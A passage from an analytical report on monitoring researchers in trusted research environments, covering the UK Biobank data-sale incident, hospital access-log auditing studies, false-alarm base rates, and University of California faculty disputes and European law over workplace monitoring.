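| Second Xiangya Hospital | Tables said to cover all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes | An unregistered postgraduate exported data from the platform with a colleague's login | Anonymous researcher, 14 April |
| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital | A screenshot of data from the Beijing project and a dataset from the Shanghai one | Unexplained, although UK Biobank believes the data came from the platform | UK Biobank, searching after the first email |
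| Tongji Hospital | Tables with some health outcomes | A temporary employee exported data from the platform through a registered researcher's account | UK Biobank, searching after the first email |
| Soochow University | A screenshot in training materials from MUMDATA, a Chinese data analytics company | Unknown | Anonymous researcher, 25 April |

The second informant also sent a sample dataset, which UK Biobank could not conclusively link to any project.

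Staff confirmed the first listing by midday on 15 April. They had written to three institutions by 17 April and told the government on 20 April. By the next morning, the listings they had reported appeared to be gone. UK Biobank closed the platform at the government's request on 23 April, nine days after the first email, and began emailing participants individually on 28 April. UK Biobank's report gives no date for any of the exports, so the time from export to discovery, which is the most useful measure of the monitoring, is unknown.

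Murray (2026), in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, reported that at least one dataset appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers, and that Alibaba did not believe anyone had bought from the three listings. This is limited reassurance, because Xianyu hosts only the advertisement and sellers deliver the data by other means, such as a cloud drive. At least two copies of participant data did change hands for the investigation, one obtained by a contractor working for UK Biobank and another by the lead researcher at Beijing Chao-Yang, who had contacted the seller.

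The Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament (2026) includes a question about how UK Biobank had satisfied itself that no further copies existed. Nothing UK Biobank has published since can rule out further copies.

### Tracing the data and searching the logs

UK Biobank's analysts traced the listings mainly from the data itself. A screenshot showing some participants' pseudonymised identifiers was enough to identify the Beijing project, because the analysts could compare the identifiers with the data UK Biobank had supplied. This method works much like the fingerprints proposed at TU Wien, although a careful seller could remove or replace the identifiers.

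It is unclear from the public record whether the logs helped. By June, UK Biobank had obtained archived audit logs from DNAnexus going back to mid-2024 and had started reviewing them. It warned that the review would take time and that the logs might be incomplete. It does not appear to have published any findings since. The report's account of how the data left relies heavily on what the institutions told UK Biobank, which had limited opportunity to verify it.

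The logs could settle whether the data leaked from Second Xiangya Hospital came from the platform. The lead researcher says the postgraduate exported the data from the platform, but the hospital's project had been running for several years and also held data downloaded under the older rules. If the logs are complete and show no matching download, the leaked data probably came from that older copy. In that case, the leak would not be evidence about the platform's monitoring.

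In two of the cases, even complete logs would show the wrong person's name, because other people exported the data through registered researchers' accounts. medConfidential's *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026) had raised a similar problem a month earlier, claiming that a lecturer in China could get approval and then let students use the data without UK Biobank knowing who they were.

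DNAnexus's monitoring covered unusual downloads, so it should have had some chance of catching the exports. UK Biobank's report doesn't state whether any of them triggered an alert. The files may have looked like ordinary results, or someone may have received an alert and not followed it up. UK Biobank also monitored the internet for exposed data, but this did not detect any of the listings, according to the independent risk expert who assisted the committee. The expert concluded that UK Biobank might never have known about the sale without the tip-off.

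An alert on a measurable event, such as 100 megabytes leaving the environment in an hour, doesn't require a complaint. It can start an inquiry within minutes, while the researcher still remembers what happened and may not yet have passed on a copy. But it detects only the events its designers thought to measure, so it may miss a small or slow export.

Investigators can use a general record to answer questions that nobody anticipated, such as whether a particular hospital exported hospital diagnoses in 2025. But they need a reason to look, and by then the data may have been outside the environment for months. A complaint makes the search much easier, because investigators who know which project to check can ignore everyone else's entries. Without one, staff could review sessions at random, but they would probably miss a single export, as the sampling calculation for the ONS service showed.

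The two platforms also differ in how much work they interrupt. All of Us can shut down one researcher's machine, whereas UK Biobank, which had no technical control to prevent a recurrence, closed the whole platform and terminated every running analysis.

### The dispute over output checks

UK Biobank defends the original download model as normal for 2012, when the software behind today's TREs did not yet exist. It also says it removes names, addresses and NHS numbers before sharing data with researchers, and that it knows of no case in 14 years in which someone re-identified a participant without the participant's cooperation.

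In the only known re-identification done with a volunteer's cooperation, Guardian journalists found the person's record using only their month and year of birth and the fact that they had had a major operation. Rocher and Morley accuse UK Biobank of downplaying the exposures and argue that individuals are often vulnerable to re-identification. Their argument is the stronger one, because someone who looks up a neighbour in a leaked file has no reason to tell UK Biobank. The lack of other known cases is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low. The Oversight Committee found a lack of hard evidence on the risk and recommended new research.

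UK Biobank's defence of its decision not to check outputs by hand is stronger. It estimated that manual checking would need more than 80 full-time staff. That seems reasonable. If every request took two people half an hour each, as it might at OpenSAFELY, 80 staff working 35 hours a week could handle 2,800 requests a week, or one from each of 20,000 researchers about every seven weeks. UK Biobank wanted an automated system instead, and began seeking suppliers in February 2026, two months before the listings came to light.

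medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), published in March, had already objected that UK Biobank claimed to run a TRE, apparently without output checking or any independent assessment against the Five Safes. UK Biobank's own plans support this criticism. In 2025, it agreed with NHS England and the government that GP records would not be available on the platform until output checks were in place, while researchers continued to use hospital diagnoses there without them.

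Without employing 80 checkers, UK Biobank could still have run an automatic check like OpenSAFELY's to hold back any file with hundreds of thousands of rows or with identifiers matching those it had supplied to the project. A determined thief could have split the file and renumbered the participants, but the check might have stopped a less careful one, which would have given staff a reason to look at the account.

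One outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called a block on downloads the most important change. *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026), a letter in Nature, argues that remote analysis can't fully prevent misuse by authorised users and calls for real-time auditing backed by legal accountability and sanctions. These positions are compatible, because output checks don't prevent misuse inside the platform.

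### Reopening the platform

UK Biobank planned to reopen the platform in stages from September 2026 but missed that date. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported on 13 November that an independent security company had cleared the platform, but UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control the health data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) lists a talk on the staged reopening for 16 December.

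Some researchers reported that the closure threatened their thesis deadlines and funding milestones. UK Biobank has extended all projects by six months. When researchers return, they will not be able to download results at first. UK Biobank then intends to introduce manual checks with limited capacity, followed by the automated system in 2027. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* also lists mandatory two-factor authentication, a 15-minute limit on inactivity and restrictions on data transfers. Some researchers remain barred because they have not removed participant data from their private code repositories.

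The Oversight Committee also recommended a dedicated security team and a review of how well the monitoring works. Both could matter as much as the output checks, because the published plans do not specify who will read the platform's logs or what will trigger an alert.

According to the committee, an incident like the one in April "should no longer be possible" with output checks in place. If the checks work, this is probably close to true for a table of 500,000 people. A thief who photographed the screen 50 rows at a time would need 10,000 photographs to copy it. Smaller leaks will still be possible, and some files will be hard to check. The committee is concerned that researchers could train an AI model on participant data and that someone could later prompt the model to reproduce the data. A checker who opened the model's weights file would see only numbers.

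## What hospital audits show about reviewing access logs

Research services publish little about what they find when they review their logs. Hospitals have published more, but their logs record a different kind of work. A doctor or nurse opens one named patient's chart at a time, usually to treat that patient, so the log shows whose chart was opened. A researcher analyses thousands of de-identified records at once, so a file-access log cannot identify the patients.

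### Millions of accesses without labels

*Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) analyzes one week of the access log at the University of Michigan Health System. About 12,000 employees opened the records of 124,000 patients, which produced about 4.5 million entries. Each entry contained the time, the user, the patient and a code for the action, such as viewing lab reports. At one minute per entry, reading the log would take 75,000 hours, the work of more than 2,100 people for a 35-hour week.

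Nearly all of those entries presumably come from people doing their jobs, and the improper ones look the same. A nurse who opens her ex-husband's chart out of curiosity creates a log entry with the same four fields as a nurse who is about to give him an injection. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to find out from another source whether she was treating him.

Hospitals could avoid some of this by letting employees open only the charts of their own patients, but such rules are hard to maintain. Medical students and junior doctors can change departments as often as once a week, and a rule that wrongly blocks a doctor could harm the patient. Hospitals therefore tend to give access to far more people than need it, and look for misuse afterwards.

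Many hospitals use simple rules to choose which accesses to review. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes software that combines personnel data with the access log to highlight staff who open the chart of a co-worker, relative, neighbour or VIP. Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems*, tested rules of this kind on 8 million accesses from one week. Five simple reasons explained between 16% and 43% of the accesses the rules flagged. An access to a co-worker's chart can be legitimate, because hospital staff are sometimes treated where they work.

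Rules also miss whatever their designers didn't think of. Imprivata's *Securing EMR data with access monitoring* gives the example of a hospital with no rule to detect staff looking up ex-girlfriends, and argues that hospitals' checks cover less than 1% of accesses. Imprivata sells monitoring software, so it has an interest in a low figure.

The lack of labels also makes it hard to measure how well a detector works, because nobody knows how many improper accesses it missed. For *Using statistical and machine learning to help institutions detect suspicious access*, Boxwala, Kim and colleagues (2011) had privacy officers label accesses from two months of real logs. Such labelling takes expert time, and many studies do without it. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* reviewed 18 studies and found that only eight reported any ground truth,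 meaning a standard for which accesses were improper. Three of the eight based it on similarity measures, which risks treating unusual work as misuse.

### Linking each access to a reason

Fabbri and LeFevre's method, explanation-based auditing, relies on the fact that a legitimate access usually has a reason and that the hospital's database often contains it. In their example, Dr Dave opens Alice's chart, and the program looks for a record that connects the two of them, such as an appointment. If Alice's appointment was with another doctor, the program would also need a record connecting that doctor to Dave, such as a shared department.

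Each type of connection is a database query that can explain thousands of log entries. The program can find common types itself for an administrator to approve. People then need to check only the accesses that no query explains.

A few simple queries, covering appointments, visits, documents and repeat accesses, explained 90% of all entries. The figure is this high because most entries were repeats, in which an employee opened a chart they had opened before. Appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11% of first accesses. An appointment normally names the doctor, so it can't explain why the doctor's nurse opened the chart.

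To fill this gap, Fabbri and LeFevre used the log to infer who works with whom. Two employees get a strong link if they open many of the same charts, and a chart that few other people open counts for more. The program sorted employees into 33 main groups. One was clearly the cancer centre, and another was psychiatry, including the medical students training there that week. A nurse's access counted as explained if someone in her group had an appointment with the patient. With these groups, the method explained over 94% of all accesses on the test day. In a separate test that added lab, medication and radiology records, it explained 73% of first accesses.

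Adding the lab, medication and radiology data also produced more false explanations. Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equally large fake one, in which random employees opened random patients' charts, and measured what share of the explained accesses were real. For the main groups, this share was about 93% with the original records but fell to 66% with the added data, meaning about a third of the explained accesses were fake.

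Random pairs also make the test easier, because real snoopers are more likely to look up a colleague or a patient on their own ward, and may well belong to the same work group as the patient's doctor. The rule about repeats worries me more, because once a nurse has opened her ex-husband's chart, the method counts every later look as explained, so reviewers have to catch her the first time.

Reviewing even the small unexplained remainder would be a lot of work. If 94% of the whole week's entries could be explained, up to 270,000 would be left, enough to occupy 129 people at one minute per entry. Many of these accesses would be innocent. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included anaesthesiology and a team of nurses who help with intravenous lines all over the hospital.

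More data can reduce the number of unexplained accesses. Fabbri and LeFevre (2012), in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, doubled the share of first accesses they could explain by adding patients' diagnoses. Fabbri's later summary, *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (Internet2, 2017), reports that the method had become a commercial product and claims that it filters out 95% to 99% of accesses. At a hospital the size of Michigan's, filtering out 99% would still leave 45,000 entries a week.

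### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a hospital has 100,000 accesses, 10 of them improper. A detector catches 90% of the improper ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It produces 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about one alert in 112 is genuine.

In general, if a share *p* of accesses is improper, and the detector flags a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the legitimate ones, the share of alerts that are genuine is:

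*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, the false-alarm rate *f* matters much more than *s*, the share caught. Raising *s* from 90% to 100% would add one true alert, while cutting *f* to 0.1% would remove 900 false ones.

| Detector | True alerts | False alerts | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
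| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%, after explanations remove 94% of legitimate accesses | 9 | 60 | 13% |

The last row shows why it helps to explain accesses before looking for suspicious ones. The result is optimistic because it holds only if the explanations never cover an improper access and the detector's error rate is no higher on unexplained accesses than on others.

In the earlier ONS example, about one alert in seven was genuine at the same false-alarm rate, mainly because misuse was assumed to be about 20 times more common. Both misuse rates are invented, and the real rates in hospitals and research services are unknown.

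### Machine-learning studies from 2026

Recent studies report good scores, but mostly on artificial logs where misuse is common. Hoang (2026), in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange*, simulated about 500 sessions in which eight hospitals and clinics shared records. The sessions included 99 planted anomalies, such as access at odd hours or long after the patient had gone home. Hoang compared fixed rules with Isolation Forest, an algorithm that picks out records that are easy to separate from the rest.

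In the baseline run, Isolation Forest found about 23% of the anomalies and wrongly flagged about 7% of normal sessions. At these rates, the hospital with 100,000 accesses would get about two true alerts and 7,000 false ones. Hoang also reports that about 77% of alerts were genuine (the precision), but the other two figures imply about 45%.

The study's main result is that the rules detected all of the planted anomalies, with a precision of about 85%, but in the baseline run they detected none. I wouldn't put much weight on the perfect detection rate, because Hoang built the rules from the same definitions as the anomalies. With the right thresholds, the rules were almost certain to detect them all.

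Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, trained a neural network to reconstruct normal accesses and flag any access it reconstructs badly. They report an F1 score of 0.93 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of anomalies found. This test also used synthetic logs, and they acknowledge that tests on real logs are rare.

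A detector with a high F1 score in testing may produce mostly false alerts in a real hospital if improper accesses are much rarer there. Suppose a tenth of the test accesses were anomalies and the detector had both a precision and a detection rate of 93%. It would wrongly flag about 0.8% of normal accesses. If only 10 in 100,000 accesses at the hospital were improper, the same error rates would produce about 780 false alerts and 9 true ones, a precision of about 1%.

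Accuracy, the share of all accesses classified correctly, is even less informative, because a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate in the example above. *Securing electronic health records against insider threats* reports accuracy of about 99% on labelled data from a UK hospital.

A service buying such software would do better to ask for the number of false alerts per 100,000 accesses. Hoang's checklist for hospitals suggests a precision of at least 60% as a possible target. If 10 of 100,000 accesses were improper, a detector that caught 9 of them could wrongly flag at most 6 of the 99,990 legitimate ones and still meet that target.

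### Emailing employees who snoop

The best evidence that acting on a log changes behaviour comes from a trial at a large US academic medical centre, reported in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022). Between January and July 2018, the hospital's monitoring system caught 444 employees opening patient records without permission. The hospital emailed 219 of them the same night to tell them that they had opened a patient's record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access is a privacy violation. It did not email the other 225.

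| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Repeat accesses involving the same patient | 4 | 313 |

The email therefore cut the share who reoffended by about 95%. The hospital later confirmed that all the accesses were breaches. It postponed all discipline until the trial was over, so punishment doesn't explain the difference. Among employees who received no warning, 27% of repeat offences came within ten days of the first, which supports sending the email quickly.

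Follow-up ranged from almost seven months for employees caught in January to a few days for those caught in late July. This shouldn't favour either group much, because the hospital caught warned and unwarned employees on the same days, but it means that 40% is probably lower than the share who would have reoffended over a longer period.

There are also reasons for caution. The title calls the trial nonrandomised, but the methods section says the warned employees were "randomly selected" without explaining how. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells monitoring to hospitals. One sentence about the statistics refers to hospitals' unreimbursed Medicaid costs and seems to belong to a different study. The trial counted only repeats that the monitoring system caught, so it would have missed a warned employee who asked a colleague to look instead. Still, the difference between 2% and 40% is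 so large that I doubt these problems explain all of it.

The repeats also show the gap in explanation-based auditing. Of the 326 repeat accesses in the unwarned group, 96% involved the same patient as before, and the rule about repeats would have treated them all as explained.

### Deterrence before a first offence

The trial shows that at least 444 employees snooped even though the hospital monitored access, and that many of them continued when nobody reacted. It can't show how many people the log had already deterred, because every participant had just broken the rules. Jiang and colleagues don't report what the employees knew about the monitoring beforehand.

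Other evidence on deterrence is self-reported. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Nursing Ethics in Shaping Information Security Culture*, published in December 2025, a nurse said she would never share her login because "the computer records every activity". An IT expert called the audit trail another reason not to look at data without permission. Both statements are believable, but people who do snoop are unlikely to tell an interviewer.

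*Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey at one Taiwanese medical centre, found that the certainty of punishment had less effect on employees' intention to comply when they perceived more monitoring. The survey used a convenience sample and measured intentions, so it is weak evidence about what people do.

Deterrence can also fail on a large scale. According to TechTarget's *Insider threats*, Huntington Hospital in New York notified about 13,000 patients in 2021 that a night-shift employee had improperly accessed information in their records. The hospital fired the employee.

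### What carries over to research

The base-rate calculation applies directly to research sessions. Any service that flags suspicious sessions needs a very low false-alarm rate or enough staff to deal with the false alerts.

Rules that flag access to the records of co-workers and neighbours work poorly in a TRE. A hospital can compare an employee's address with a patient's, but a TRE operator often holds no names or addresses to compare. Comparing a researcher's activity with that of colleagues is also harder, because Berg may be the only person on her project, whereas Michigan had 12,000 employees, many doing similar work.

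An approved project plan could serve the same purpose as the appointment. If the plan covers heart admissions by age and medication, a program could treat any command that uses only those columns as explained and send a command that uses the pregnancy column to a reviewer. This could reveal the unapproved drug study described earlier, but it would miss Berg filtering the table by her neighbour's age and medication, because the plan includes those columns.

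The plan is also weaker evidence than an appointment. An appointment is specific to one patient and one date, and often someone other than the snooper recorded it. Berg writes her own plan, months in advance, and someone else only approves it. The plan is weaker still for exploratory analysis, which has no fixed expected pattern. Berg might have a good reason to look at pregnancy, such as checking whether doctors avoid one of the drugs for pregnant patients. Reviewers using a narrow plan would flag a lot of honest exploration like this, but almost any access would fit a broad one.

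One solution is to ask Berg for a reason when she departs from the plan. Fabbri and LeFevre reject this for hospitals because doctors open too many charts to justify each one. Researchers depart from their plans much less often than doctors open charts, so typing a sentence each time would burden them less. A researcher could lie, but a reviewer could then compare that specific claim with the commands that followed.

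The email warning is probably the easiest finding to apply, and All of Us already sends a form to researchers who trigger its download alerts. Everyone in the hospital trial had broken the rules, but most flagged researchers would be innocent, so the message should ask researchers what they were doing instead of accusing them. It is not known whether a question works as well as a warning. A research service could test the question by sending it to a random half of the researchers whose alerts are not urgent and comparing how often each half triggers another alert.

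## Privacy objections to monitoring researchers

When someone emails Anna Berg to ask why she opened an unexpected column, she also learns that someone has been looking at her work. Faculty at the University of California (UC) have argued with their administration about such monitoring for a decade, and much of the correspondence is public. Their disputes were about campus networks and general work computers, not TREs. People use those computers for everything from grant applications to private email, so monitoring them can reveal more about a person than a recording of one remote session.

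### Network monitoring after the 2015 breach

In July 2015, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) disclosed a serious cyberattack and notified 4.5 million patients, although it had no evidence that the attackers had obtained anyone's information. The University of California's central administration hired a security company to analyse network traffic at every campus. Professors at Berkeley learned of the monitoring that December.

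*UCOP Ordered Spyware Installed on UC Data Networks* (2016), a blog post, reproduces two emails from Berkeley faculty about the monitoring equipment. According to the first, it could capture everything that entered or left the campus network and store more than 30 days of it. The second describes a narrower practice of storing web addresses and the senders and recipients of emails. The professors didn't know exactly which data went to the vendor, so their evidence is stronger on what the equipment could do than on how it was used. They also wrote that Berkeley's technical staff had objected to the equipment, did not control it, and were under orders to keep it secret.

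UC's leaders replied with letters and policy guidance (University of California, 2016). UC's electronic communications policy normally requires consent before anyone examines the contents of a person's messages. It exempts routine security monitoring, provided that staff look at no more content than necessary. If Berg's office computer contacted an address known to belong to attackers, a program would first check technical details such as the address and the time. A person would read the message only if those details weren't enough. Reading further would require her consent or, typically, a senior official's approval.

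The footnotes weaken these assurances. According to one, the policy doesn't require this step-by-step review. Another allows staff to report obvious illegal activity they come across by accident. According to a third, outsiders can use California's Public Records Act to request far more of a professor's records than the security team may look at. The university also promised to store the data for only "a limited time", without giving a number of days.

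Secrecy was the main grievance. According to the Berkeley emails, UC's chief information officer told faculty on 21 December that UC would remove the equipment and disclose it publicly. Three weeks later, a campus committee heard that the monitoring would continue undisclosed. UC's president, Janet Napolitano, replied that the university had announced the hiring of a security firm along with the attack. She said it was withholding details because it faced 17 lawsuits and because the details would help attackers. That is a fair reason to keep technical details private, but it doesn't explain why local staff had to hide the system's existence.

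UC's faculty share in running the university through the Academic Senate, whose computing committee, UCACC, questioned the officials responsible. UCACC's *Minutes of Meeting* (2016) record that members thought the immediate response to the attack appropriate, but the committee's *Annual Report 2015-2016* (2016) calls the lack of consultation "a serious failure of shared governance".

Faculty gained a say in how UC monitored them, but not in whether it did. The Senate Source's *Senate Responds to Cybersecurity Concerns* (2016) describes a revised charter that gave faculty three seats on the committee that oversees cyber risk and three more on its advisory board. Network monitoring stayed compulsory everywhere, but campuses could decide whether to add a second set of tools from the company FireEye. The *2015-2016 Annual Report* (2016) of UCAF, the Senate's academic freedom committee, noted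 that whether monitoring would happen at all was "not open to debate".

### Security software on research computers

Eight years later, UC took away much of the campuses' choice. In February 2024, its next president, Michael Drake, told every campus to install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software by 28 May 2025 on all computers covered by UC's standards. EDR runs on each computer, looks for signs of an attack, and lets a security team investigate or isolate the machine remotely. UC chose Trellix, the successor to FireEye.

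In *Information Security Investment Plans*, Steintrager (2024) sent Drake the Senate's objections and a detailed letter from UCACC. The committee had learned of the order weeks late, through rumours from IT staff. A campus that failed to comply would pay 15% more for cyber insurance, and a department could owe up to $500,000 towards the cost of an incident. Heads of non-compliant units would need the chancellor's approval for a pay rise. UCACC feared that "unit heads" might include any professor with a research grant, and that this could discourage people from applying for grants. It also pointed out that many laboratories run old instruments from computers too outdated to meet the standards, and said it had seen no data on whether EDR worked.

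Much of the argument was about what Trellix can monitor. University of California's *Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR) Overview* assures faculty that UC doesn't use the software for surveillance. Two more detailed pages, University of California's *Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR) FAQs* and UC San Diego's *Secure Connect*, give similar assurances but also list exceptions.

| Subject | Assurance | Exception |
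|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | The software does not track browsing history | Investigators may collect addresses visited, downloads and form history |
| Documents | The software does not collect their contents | The security contractor may take documents with macros that it strongly suspects are malicious |
| Timing | Monitoring starts only when there is a threat | The software watches for threats continuously and also reports basic events, such as the last user to log in |
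| Whole disk | Staff cannot retrieve files at will | The software can copy a full disk, which San Diego allows only under UC policy |

Trained staff at UC or its contractor, Mandiant, review the alerts. An alert normally includes a snapshot of about ten minutes of system activity, and Mandiant keeps alert data for 13 months by default. UC San Diego acknowledges that the software has capabilities the campus does not intend to use. It also reports that its team had not needed a full copy of anyone's machine in the previous five years.

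Faculty who trust the university may still worry about who else could get the data. In *Assembly Resolution on Use of Trellix and Similar Monitoring Software*, Cheung (2025) forwarded the Senate assembly's demand for immediate suspension, which had passed by 27 votes to 6 with 14 abstentions. The resolution warned that the US government might obtain faculty data without a warrant, because Trellix belongs to a partnership in which companies and a federal agency share information about threats. UC responds in its FAQs that Trellix shares nothing voluntarily and requires a formal legal request, but this doesn't address fears about the legal requests themselves. UC had recently released names from Berkeley to a federal civil rights office, which made the worry topical.

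Ownership of the computer matters too. Saklawi (2025), in *UC faculty concerned over lack of consultation, privacy on cybersecurity software*, quotes a union officer who said that UC doesn't usually give lecturers computers. The union was bargaining to keep Trellix off lecturers' personal computers. Barish (2025), in *Request for a freeze on the rollout of the new cybersecurity software*, wrote for the Riverside campus's senate that faculty widely accepted other security measures, namely security training and multifactor authentication.

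The university did not suspend the software. Williams (2025), its chief information officer, answered that the president remained committed to full implementation and that more than 600 colleges and universities used Trellix. In October, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP, 2025) again urged UC to stop, arguing that the policy violated academic freedom and shared governance. Campuses were by then reporting over 90% compliance with the security requirements, according to UCACC's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) for that month. Williams admitted to communication problems over privacy and said he was setting up a group to review privacy standards for the software.

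The later changes have been modest. UCACC's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) for December record that a new president had paused university-wide messages about EDR while he coordinated a response, and that IT administrators had suggested faculty oversight through UCACC. By April 2026, every campus had a process for letting people opt out if they had a good reason, according to UCACC's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). UC Systemwide Procurement's *CrowdStrike* (2026) then announced an agreement with a new supplier, starting 18 July, that includes negotiated privacy terms.

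Changing supplier may do little to address the privacy objections. Berkeley Lab's *How is CrowdStrike Falcon data used?* describes a separate installation that collects account names, suspicious programs and the names of files linked to threats, much as Trellix does. CrowdStrike was also among the first members of the same federal partnership.

### What TRE users have said

Published complaints from TRE users about session recording are hard to find. The privacy concerns raised in the EU consultation described earlier come closest, but most respondents were organisations, so their answers don't show how individual researchers feel.

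Users may accept recording as a fair condition of access to confidential data. But people who find the conditions unacceptable never become users, and researchers whose next paper depends on a service have a reason not to criticise it. Many users may also not know what is recorded, since SecureLab and the ONS service disclose so little. An operator could learn more by adding an anonymous question about recording to its user survey and asking people who abandoned their applications why they did.

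### How the objections apply inside a TRE

**Unpublished ideas.** Berg's commands show which hypotheses she tested and which failed, long before she publishes anything. This could hurt her in a system like OSSDIP, where the hospital that owns the data can watch her recordings and may employ researchers working on the same question. UC responded to this objection by saying that its software doesn't read research content, but a TRE that records the screen does capture that content. The TRE could bar anyone with a competing project from reviewing her sessions. The hospital would still know her general question from her application, but not every idea she had tried.

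The risk of capturing personal material is the strongest objection to monitoring a work laptop, but it is a much weaker objection in a TRE, which normally has no email and little or no web access. A video of Berg's session would show patient records and R code, and perhaps a rude remark about her supervisor in a code comment. The objection is strong again when the operator monitors her own device or films the room she is in.

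**Performance and discipline.** A session log also shows when Berg started work, how long she paused and how often her code failed. A head of department could misuse this to judge her productivity. UC's policy forbids using security data for unrelated purposes, and a TRE could adopt the same rule. The rule can't exclude discipline altogether, because the log is kept partly to prove misuse of data. The UK Data Service may share a user's information with her institution "where necessary for the administration of the Service", and could usefully add that this excludes performance reviews.

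**Exploratory work.** The University of California's academic freedom committee worried that monitoring would discourage faculty from visiting some websites. In a trusted research environment, a researcher might avoid an unusual column of data because she doesn't want to explain why she looked at it. Nobody appears to have measured how common this is. The expectation of being questioned may deter honest exploration as well as snooping. Operators can reduce this problem by telling researchers plainly that following up an odd result within an approved project is not a breach.

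**Consent as a condition of access.** Berg has to accept recording before she can use OSSDIP, so her agreement is not entirely free. The usual reply is that she can choose another dataset, while many of the patients never had a choice about being in this one. That is a good argument for some monitoring, but not for every kind. San Diego states that installing Trellix does not count as consent to have one's communications examined.

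### Researchers as partners

Felix Ritchie, who co-wrote the Five Safes account cited earlier, has argued with several colleagues that data services should treat researchers as partners in protecting data rather than as suspects. On this view, most breaches come from misunderstanding or impatience. Researchers who know why a rule exists are more likely to follow it, and those who trust the staff are more likely to report a mistake. A service that relies on surveillance and threats may teach people to hide their mistakes.

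UC's experience gives this some support. According to the committee's October 2025 minutes, installation went fairly smoothly at Santa Cruz, where the campus had consulted faculty from the beginning and granted exceptions to those who needed them. At San Diego, the chief information officer attends every meeting of the local faculty committee, and this has built trust, according to the December minutes. These are brief reports from committee members, and the campuses differ in other ways, but the reports are consistent with the hospital trial, where an email warning worked without any punishment.

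Partnership works less well with people the service doesn't know. Goodwill between UK Biobank and its registered researchers would not have reached the postgraduate who reportedly exported its data with a colleague's login. An operator therefore still needs logs, but it could let researchers see their own, explain what activity prompts questions and ask for their side before suspending anyone. In urgent cases, such as a large export in progress, it has to act before asking.

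### Monitoring law in Europe

UC's disputes depended largely on its internal policy. European researchers also have legal protection. The leading case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. A Romanian company had asked an engineer to open a Yahoo Messenger account for customer enquiries. It monitored the account, produced transcripts that included messages to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him for using the account privately. The court found that Romania's courts had failed to protect his right to private life. He knew the company banned personal use, but the Romanian courts had not established whether it had warned him that it might read his messages.

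Under the judgment, national courts should consider whether the employer gave notice in advance, how far the monitoring went, what justified it and whether something less intrusive would have worked. They should also consider the consequences for the employee and the safeguards against abuse. An employer needs a stronger justification to read the content of messages than to record when someone sent them. By analogy, a TRE would need a better reason to record Berg's screen than to log which files she opened.

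The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, takes a similar approach in its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers. It can be broken down into four tests for Berg's session:

- **Necessity:** the operator needs the recording for a specific purpose, and a less intrusive record, such as a file-access log, would not achieve it.
- **Proportionality:** the benefit justifies the intrusion. Video is easier to defend for detailed hospital records than for a harmless teaching dataset.
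- **Notice:** Berg knows before she logs in what the system records, why, and who may see it. "Continuously monitored", the phrase ONS uses, leaves most of this out.
- **Retention:** the operator deletes the recording once it no longer serves the purpose.

Screen capture failed these tests in France in December 2024, when the regulator, CNIL, fined a property company €40,000. The company's software took regular screenshots of employees' computers and counted periods without keyboard or mouse activity as possible idle time. The company also filmed staff continuously, with sound. CNIL objected partly because the screenshots could capture private messages and passwords. A TRE has a better case because it records only activity inside the environment, and does so to protect patients rather than to measure effort. That case would be much weaker if the operator also counted researchers' pauses,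 as the French company did with its employees.

The UK guidance may not cover Berg directly. It uses "worker" broadly enough to include contractors and volunteers, but she is doing her own research, not working for the TRE that records her. Data protection law does cover her, because it applies to anyone whose personal data an organisation handles. If her university obtained the recording, it would also have to meet its duties as her employer.

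Organisations need a legal basis to handle personal data under this law. UK Data Service's *Privacy Statement* gives contract as the basis for filming researchers who use controlled data in its Safe Room or in SafePods. It uses consent for less consequential things, such as recording visitors' dietary requirements. Consent would suit filming poorly, because a researcher could withdraw it halfway through a session and the camera would have to stop. But the filming has to be necessary for providing the secure access that the contract promises, and writing it into the contract isn't enough to justify it.

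The legal basis for the monitoring also affects whether Berg can object to it. The general right to object applies when an organisation relies on a public task or its legitimate interests, but not when it relies on a contract. The Service's statement nonetheless lists a right to restrict or object to processing. If Berg asks the Service to delete her data, it may keep a record of which controlled data she downloaded and when, because it would need that record to investigate a breach.

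### Less intrusive designs

The simplest way to improve privacy is to record only inside the secure environment. The operator captures the remote desktop on its own server and installs nothing on the researcher's laptop, so private email there stays out of the recording. This gives up very little security, because monitoring software on the laptop couldn't detect someone photographing the screen with a phone either.

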